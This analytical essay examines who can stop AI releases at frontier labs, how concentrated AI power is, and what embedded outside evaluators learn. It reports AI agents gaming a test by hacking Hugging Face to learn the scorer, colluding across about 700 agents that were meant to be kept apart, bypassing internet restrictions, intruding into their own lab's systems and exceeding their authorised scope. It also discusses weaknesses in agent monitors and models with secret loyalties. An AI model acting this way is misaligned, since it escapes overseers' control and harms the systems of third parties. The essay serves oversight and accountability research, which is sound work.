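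The prospectus also helps estimate what a delay would cost. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That puts pressure on it to keep selling. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and The Tech Portal reports that the share sale and a private placement raised another $107.3 billion. Anthropic could almost certainly afford to hold back a model for several months.

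It is less clear whether Anthropic would stop a release. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow the pace of frontier development alone, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model while staying in the race. Investors and worried citizens could still expect quite different things from the company.

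OpenAI has given outsiders nothing comparable. It filed its own IPO papers confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Bonifacic's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (2026) notes that the company announced the filing only because it expected a leak. No public version seems to have appeared by late November. American rules require a public version at least 15 days before a company starts formally pitching its shares to investors.

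### OpenAI's reorganisations

Charters and prospectuses change slowly, but OpenAI has rearranged its safety teams several times since it dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024. That July it moved the head of Preparedness to a research job. In September it created a Mission Alignment team, and in October it disbanded AGI Readiness, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment. Its six or seven members moved to other jobs, and its leader became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine for a fast-moving company.

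The team names are misleading because they make the closures look like a steady retreat from alignment. According to OpenAI, Mission Alignment mainly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. The superalignment team did research, and AGI Readiness gave advice. No public evidence shows that any of the three could veto a release, so closing them did not clearly change who could. The closures may still have weakened the case for caution inside the company, since leaders lost people whose job was to think about long-term risks. But OpenAI also appointed a new head of Preparedness the same month it closed Mission Alignment.

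A change in the Safety Advisory Group's membership would probably matter more for releases than the end of Mission Alignment, but outsiders would be less likely to hear about it because no team with a memorable name would close.

### Inside the research teams or apart from them?

When OpenAI closes a safety team, it often moves the staff into other teams, and there is a good case for doing so. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can notice problems early, when they are easier to fix. They learn which tests are feasible and can write code that product engineers will accept, as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tries to do. They also know more about the model than a reviewer who first sees it a week before launch, and in Aghion and Tirole's model that knowledge gives a subordinate real authority.

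The drawback is that a researcher's pay and promotion may depend on a manager who wants to launch. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigation found that NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for schedules or costs, that would have to approve any waiver of a technical requirement.

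A separate team can object more freely, but colleagues may avoid it or tell it as little as possible. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were in this position and lacked both an insider's influence and an inspector's authority.

The best arrangement probably puts most safety staff inside research teams and has a small separate group review their findings and report to the board. An outsider judging a real lab should ask who sets the reviewers' pay, whether the reviewers can see raw test results, and whether they can contact a director without their manager's permission. These details matter more than the team's place on an organisation chart.

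### The pauses around GPT-6 Astra

Two recent decisions at OpenAI show how hard it is to tell from an outcome who was responsible. On 7 August 2026, three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

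On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The safety team may have prevailed. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development as well as at launch for any model at the Critical level. If that rule still applied, whoever decided that Astra might be Critical had a great deal of authority. Preparedness staff may have insisted on the classification, or executives who had already decided to pause may have used it as the reason.

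Leaders may also have paused for reasons of their own. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems. Even an executive with no interest in long-term AI risk would want to repair the test environment before the agents did it again.

Outside pressure is also a plausible explanation for the August pauses. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry was already under way in July, so it could have influenced them. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry in September, too late to have had an effect.

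Outsiders also can't tell how much the pauses hurt OpenAI, because they don't know when it originally meant to release Astra. thezvi thought the model was impressive and that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter. The pauses evidently did not ruin OpenAI's competitive position, so they are weaker evidence of a safety team's power than a long, damaging delay would be.

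### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's later decision looks more costly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

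The reported reason suggests that the safety team prevailed. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, since customers would be giving it access to their files and systems. Commercial timing could also have contributed. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available. thezvi was already looking ahead to a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have given up only a few weeks of sales.

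OpenAI was also under outside pressure at the time. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites, and the company signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day after the *Journal*'s report.

The table lists evidence that would help to separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | August pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra |
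|---|---|---|
| The safety team prevailed | A dated recommendation to pause, which managers first resisted | A written objection from safety staff while launch preparations were still under way |
| Leaders had other reasons | Engineering or security memos that called for repairs before anyone mentioned the framework | Discussions of customer trials, liability or the comparison with Opus 5.5 |
| Outside pressure prevailed | Demands from officials, Microsoft or Hugging Face before 7 August | Contacts with officials, lawyers or investors between 20 and 28 September, followed by a change of plan |

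An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing records matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks the three explanations for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are equally likely. She thinks the chance that OpenAI would cite failed safety tests is 90 per cent if the safety team prevailed, 50 per cent if leaders had other reasons, and 60 per cent if outside pressure decided the matter. After the *Journal*'s report, the probability that the safety team prevailed rises from 33 to 45 per cent, so she should still think it more likely that one of the other two explanations is correct.

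Now suppose someone found a dated internal document in which the safety team objected to the release. If she thought the chance of finding one was 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 under the three explanations, her probability that the team prevailed would rise to 72 per cent, more than twice the change produced by the public explanation.

The explanations can also be true together. Executives reportedly dismissed staff warnings about monitoring in the months before the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, the same staff may have found it much easier to win arguments, because everyone could see the harm a mistake could do. If so, their real authority came partly from outside pressure and could fade with the scandal.

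The shelving is fairly good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that safety staff can stop one when executives disagree about what the result means.

### Three questions for the labs

Labs could make these inferences easier by publishing who decides. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions for every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. The first is who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes. The second is who outside it checks the decision and what that person can do after disagreeing. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

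A good answer from a company must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the company should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an untested power to stop as "a claim, not a fact". They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most revealing figure, so they don't want to rank labs by how often they stop releases. The number of changed decisions would help distinguish a veto that colleagues respect from one they ignore.

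Existing documents show only in part who can stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have published which officers or committees decide, and OpenAI's foundation committee has an explicit power to halt a release. Outsiders can name Altman or Amodei as the person with final executive responsibility. The public still doesn't know how many launches safety staff challenged last year or how many of those launches changed. OpenAI showed that it can stop a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not publicly named who made the decision.

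Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most labs an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. When AI is used to build AI, they want each lab to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. These figures would show whether checking is falling behind building, although a lab could improve them by checking less thoroughly.

One comparison for the power to stop a release is a rocket launch, in which controllers check with every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. The Challenger launch shows a weakness in the comparison, because Morton Thiokol overruled its own engineers and told NASA to go ahead. Naming an officer who can stop a release is a safeguard only if the people who understand the danger can reach her and she has nothing to lose by listening to them.

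Rosenbacke and colleagues think one lab could start publishing its decisions on its own, with little competitive disadvantage. They may underestimate the legal risk. A record that an executive overrode a warning would be very useful to California's lawyers, for instance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor read the full record while the public sees a summary. This would protect the staff who objected but not the executive, because the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. The prospect of identifying such executives is a good reason to want the record, but it also makes labs likely to resist.

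### When AI agents do the checking

It is becoming harder to tell who decides as labs give more work to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research call this process "handoff" and divide it into the handoff of work, review and decisions. They consider the handoff of work nearly complete, since Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase.

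According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. This isn't necessarily negligent, because most of the records are probably dull and good filters would find the worst ones, but it makes the reviewers heavily dependent on the filters.

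Companies have gone less far in handing decisions to AI than in handing over other work. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. In their detailed discussion, however, they conclude that people still set the general direction and make the important go/no-go decisions, and that AI agents may soon begin to take these over. This more cautious account fits their evidence better. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, but this does not show that Claude decides whether to release anything.

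Real authority could still shift before formal authority does. Suppose agents design the safety tests, run them and summarise the results, and a safety officer reads the two-page summary and signs. She keeps her title and her veto, but like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, she now bases her decision largely on the summary. Outsiders who check the safety framework would see no change, because it would still name her as the person with the veto.

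Agents can leave detailed logs for investigators, while a conversation between two executives may leave no record. Someone with access to the logs could find out which results an agent omitted from a summary. Pistillo and colleagues want an American government centre for AI standards to set up a task force to decide what labs must report about handoff, especially about review and decisions. Labs now publish figures on handoff voluntarily and measure them in different ways, so officials can't easily compare them.

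A useful report would include how often a person read the underlying evidence before approving a release, and how often she rejected an agent's recommendation. If she accepted 1,000 recommendations out of 1,000, the figure would be as ambiguous as an unused veto, because the agents may have been right every time or she may have stopped reading. Airport security tests whether screeners are paying attention by using software to insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A lab could similarly give its safety officer a few deliberately flawed safety assessments and let an independent observer count how many she rejects.

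## Is influence gathering in a few developers, and how is that measured?

A safety team can stop only its own lab's releases. One cautious lab would make little difference if ten labs could build the next dangerous model. If only two could, the people running them would have great influence over everyone else. Outsiders' conclusions about whether influence is gathering in a few labs depend heavily on what they count.

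### Six things to count

Computing power is probably the best-documented measure of influence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much five labs had at the end of 2025. In equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, the estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The OpenAI estimate is based on the electrical power the company says it uses. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products, so DeepMind could have had anything from 1 million to 2.5 million, and outsiders can't be sure which lab had the most computing power.

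OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies that own them. As a result, OpenAI hardly appears among the owners, though it may be the largest user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

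Capital spending also mainly shows what the owners are doing. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Past spending appears in audited accounts, but plans can change, and Amazon's total includes spending on warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates spending across the whole AI industry at nearly $1 trillion a year.

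The revenue figures are weaker evidence. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Companies usually calculate such figures by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12, which can mislead when sales are changing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's prospectus is a better source for past periods because it includes audited accounts. Google and Meta earn much of their return on AI through advertising, so they have no comparable figure.

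Outsiders can test the capability of any model they can use. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many test results into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the second-highest, 56. The two-point gap could easily disappear if the company weighted the tests differently, and the index excludes models that labs have not released.

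OpenAI has around one billion users, by Epoch AI's count. But counting users treats someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Measuring how much text models process avoids this problem, but most public data on this come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19 per cent of usage in July 2026, and that Chinese developers together had about 66 per cent. People who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch models, so its data probably make the market look more competitive than it is. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that even on OpenRouter, a few commercial providers dominated programming, translation and legal and health work in 2025.

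Research talent is the hardest to count. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many leading researchers each lab employed in 2026, and total headcounts include salespeople. SignalFire found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were far more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, but that doesn't measure either lab's share of the world's talent. A count of full takeovers would also miss deals in which a lab acquires people without buying a whole company. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to run Meta's AI work.

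### From shares to a single number

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of the firms in a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the HHI rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10, or 400.

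A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a market with an HHI of 3,000 is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized firms.

American competition agencies use the HHI to help decide which mergers to challenge. In 2023 they lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500, set in their 2010 guidelines, to 1,800. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of blockchain networks, shows that such a revision can move the same data into a different category. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the HHI for language-model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the same period. The paper classifies the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, but under the current guidelines it is highly concentrated.

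### How the definition of the market changes the answer

Epoch's estimates of computing power make a good test because they give a figure for each lab. If the five labs are the whole market, their shares are roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, and the HHI is about 2,220. Any market defined as five firms will count as highly concentrated, whatever their shares, because the minimum score for five firms is 2,000, which they reach when they are all the same size.

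The market could instead be defined as all the AI computing power in the world. Epoch's reference estimate is that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. The five labs used about 38 per cent of that, and their squared shares contribute only about 325 to the HHI. Other users would raise the HHI, but not by much if they are numerous and small. If installation was slow and only 12 million H100 equivalents were operating, the five labs would contribute about 580.

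The right definition depends on the question. A study of who can train the next frontier model should look mainly at the five labs, because a bank that uses AI chips to detect fraud isn't competing with them. If the question is whether a new lab could find enough chips, the study should also include other users of AI chips.

The table adds figures that Akimitsu collected for other definitions.

| What counts as the market | HHI | Main weakness |
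|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by five labs, end of 2025 | About 2,220 | Five firms can't score below 2,000 |
| All AI computing power in use, end of 2025 | At least 325 | Includes chips used for unrelated work |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | Gives every model equal weight |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | About 5,540 | Covers only 23 models, up to July |
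| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 1,150 | Covers one platform, whose customers can easily switch |
| Cloud services, 2025 | 1,410 | Includes ordinary business computing |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 8,100 | Relies on an estimate that one firm, TSMC, has 90% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | None to speak of, since only ASML makes them |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on models, the least concentrated part of the industry. The evidence is persuasive for chips but less so for models, because their low concentration scores come from OpenRouter and from a measure that counts minor and major releases equally. A supplier's monopoly also doesn't automatically give labs power. ASML's position constrains OpenAI and Anthropic alike, although a lab that can pay for scarce chips years in advance may leave fewer for its rivals.

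### Models converge while chips concentrate

No lab's model stays ahead for long, which is the best evidence that influence isn't simply consolidating. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both by the end of the month.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. The gap was slightly smaller when Epoch last measured it, in October 2025. A customer who dislikes a lab's prices or rules can therefore switch to an open-weight model about as good as the best closed model of four months ago.

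Both facts are weaker evidence against concentration than they seem. The lead changed hands between two companies, which would also happen if those two dominated the field and competed hard. The four-month gap is between open models and models that labs have released. If a lab uses a new model internally for two months before release, the lab is about six months ahead of the open models.

Control of chips and money could also concentrate while models become more alike. An open-weight model is free to download, but serving it to millions of people takes many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share was growing. If two labs start with 20 per cent and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five.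 Epoch doesn't present this as a forecast, and the labs might not find enough money or chips to sustain that growth.

The data fit this mixed picture fairly well. OpenAI's share of language-model services has roughly halved since 2023, while chip ownership has become more concentrated. If this continues, a leading lab's main advantage may be how many copies of a model it can run, and the model's quality may matter less.

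### What market shares leave out

Suppose the firm with 40 per cent of a market buys a quarter of the firm with 30 per cent. The HHI stays the same, although the two firms now have less reason to compete. A modified index accounts for partial ownership, but economists can use it only if they know how much control each stake gives the investor. Google holds shares in Anthropic, rents chips to it and competes with it, and no market share reflects all three relationships.

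In January 2024 the FTC used its legal powers to order Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what FTC staff learned. The press had already reported that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. It had also reported that the labs had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services.

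The FTC's staff found that the labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". To use invented figures, a cloud company that invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion of it back as sales risks much less than $4 billion. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Some companies' internal documents discussed the possibility of the investor eventually buying the lab.

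Readers often can't tell which partnership contains which term, because the FTC had to anonymise or redact confidential details. The staff also warned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Ferguson (2025) dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

The companies supplied their information by September 2024. Since then, the labs have become less tied to a single partner, but they have more contracts with companies they compete against. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, but it has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power from xAI, a rival. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that, under terms Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated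 in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. OpenAI's revenue therefore understates how widely people use its models.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to map these relationships from public sources. They searched for news about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents published between November 2022 and October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies had about 80 per cent of the relationships. The data show how money and services can flow in a loop. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys cloud services from Microsoft. This doesn't show that the same dollars went all the way round.

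Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The best-connected companies' share of relationships rose, while the HHI, a standard index of concentration, fell. Both can happen when many small companies join a network. The map also counts reported relationships, not their value, and about 80 per cent of the relationships appear in only one document. Even the size of a well-publicised deal can be unclear. On the same day in February 2026, news outlets described Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI as up to $100 billion and as roughly $20 billion.

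Some of this information is public because listed companies disclose large investments and commitments in their filings. Prices, exclusivity terms and rights to advance notice usually stay private unless a regulator or court obtains them. The FTC is still gathering information, and by February 2026 it had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, partly about how Microsoft bundles AI with other products, according to *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*, Sophia's summary of a Bloomberg report.

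### Lobbying and seats at the table

In the United States, companies that employ federal lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and on which issues. *MIT Technology Review* used these reports to show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The reports are public, so anyone can update the figure. The reports don't show what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it, and an executive who lobbies only occasionally may not have to register.

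Political donations can be much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political group that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Such groups must name their donors, but some non-profits that campaign on the same issues don't have to.

Access to governments is partly visible too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Outsiders know who signed it and what they promised, but not who wrote the first draft or which commitments were removed at the companies' request. The signatory list is also an imperfect guide to power over AI. Microsoft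 and Amazon did not sign, although they own far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Signing did not obviously protect anyone from investigation. News of the FTC's inquiry came only a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency was expected to demand information within weeks (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). An inquiry into consumer harm may reveal little about how much influence the labs have over policy.

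### Power from AI used only inside a lab

All these measures could miss a lab that pulled ahead by automating its own research, as in the scenario Stix and colleagues describe. Such a lab would have a reason to sell less of its best AI, because customers and rivals could learn from it. A few people might eventually control abilities that no government or competitor could match, or even knew about.

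A short lead could matter much more if AI speeds up research. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of its rivals when AI makes its research three times as fast. The lab can then do a year's worth of ordinary research in four months. If its rivals get the same speed-up four months later, they will still be four months behind, but the gap in capability will be three times as large.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what else would have to happen for a powerful lab to produce a powerful clique. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other staff, who can refuse. AI that did their work might not refuse, especially if its makers had secretly trained it to be loyal to them.

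| Premise | What outsiders can observe | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of a lab's research | Figures that labs choose to publish | Whether those figures measure the work that matters |
| This speeds up progress | How quickly public models improve | How much of the improvement comes from AI and how much from extra chips |
| The lab keeps its best systems to itself | Release dates, and computing power that grows faster than sales | Models it never announces |
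| Rivals can't catch up | The gap between public models | The gap between internal models |
| A small group controls the systems | Voting rights and board seats | Who can give the systems instructions, and whether they have hidden loyalties |

Secrecy makes some reassuring evidence hard to interpret. If a leading lab stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would seem to catch up on public tests. Converging scores on these tests are therefore good evidence that customers have a choice, but weak evidence that no lab has a large private lead.

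Critics of the argument doubt that a clever system would lead so easily to power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption usually takes decades. An AI system doing research in a data centre can't win an election, run a factory or command an army without outside help. Research may also speed up less than the argument assumes, because experiments need chips. Epoch AI expects growth in the labs' computing power to slow within a few years unless the world economy changes dramatically.

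A lab that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars needs revenue, which gives it another reason not to keep its best product off the market. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because staff change jobs and take ideas with them. Lab researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether labs would keep such models to themselves, and only a minority of interviewees raised concentrated power as a concern.

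These objections make a sudden, secret takeover look unlikely. They are weaker against a gradual version, in which a lab sells good models, uses better ones internally for a few months, and spends the revenue on more chips. Labs already do all three to some extent. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the gap between their internal and released models is growing.

### Which kind of concentration is easier to see

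Outsiders can learn much more about concentration among labs than about power inside one. A large data centre needs land, electricity, permits and chips, and each involves other organisations that keep their own records. For example, xAI made an agreement with a state regulator to remove temporary gas turbines in Mississippi. Suppliers report sales to their shareholders, customers notice price changes, and researchers can compare one source with another. These checks limit how wrong an estimate can be, though some uncertainty remains.

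Nearly everyone who knows what happens inside a lab works for the company. A manager can overrule a safety researcher in a short conversation that leaves no invoice, permit or entry in anyone else's accounts. Epoch can estimate OpenAI's total computing power from outside to within about 30 per cent, but it has no comparable way to estimate how much of that power safety researchers at the company get to use.

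## What do outside evaluators learn when a lab lets them in?

Someone with access to OpenAI's internal systems could probably find out in an afternoon how much computing power its safety researchers get. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but belong to another organisation, are the first outsiders who might have such access. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host some in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

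### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model by sending it tasks over the internet and studying its answers. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that such testing reveals little about how a lab uses the model internally, such as what its AI agents can access, how well the lab monitors them and who responds to an alarm. A lab could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but they would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly.

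Apollo Research makes a related argument about training. It doubts that testing the final model is enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, so it wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model and the rewards used in training. It also wants them to examine how the developer responded to warning signs, which is partly a matter of how people at the lab behaved.

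For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In March one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that access matters, because a tester without it would probably have missed that weakness.

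Labs have their own security reason to prefer on-site evaluators to remote ones. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet, and an evaluator's network may be less secure than the lab's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year, although it believed they had not accessed anything sensitive. A lab can reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to use its laptops in its offices.

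### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed how much outside evaluators can achieve in a short visit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August because they had questions, first about how the company had put together the data and then about what was missing from it. They spent six days on site in total.

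The three evaluators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. If all three worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day. They had AI agents do much of the reading, though they considered these agents often unreliable. Wijk said the main problem was that they were "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents they were analysing.

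The inquiry still changed what outsiders knew. In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators had six days of visits instead of the two OpenAI first offered, and the extra time also made their account more complete and corrected some errors. During the first two visits, they thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third, they learned it was an agent's name. Cotra said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days.

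Wijk and colleagues disclosed that their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and Charnock and colleagues add that they couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It let Wijk and colleagues print 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased others, and said the report noted any other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

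The scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI confined the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the final week. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation, its plans to fix the problems, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought that intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

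OpenAI's own report did not fill this gap. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) complained that the company had reflected very little on its decisions and safety culture. So readers of both reports could learn in detail how the agents organised themselves, but not whether executives had dismissed staff warnings about monitoring. The *New York Times* later reported that they had.

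### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 November, on separate terms for each evaluator, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting the internal workings of models.

Both companies had tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The company now can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with METR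 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

The most detailed terms for outside access to OpenAI are Apollo's, which thezvi quotes at length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
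|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six people | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What each agreed task requires, without the internal Slack messaging system |
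| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: OpenAI chooses, and Apollo may suggest names |
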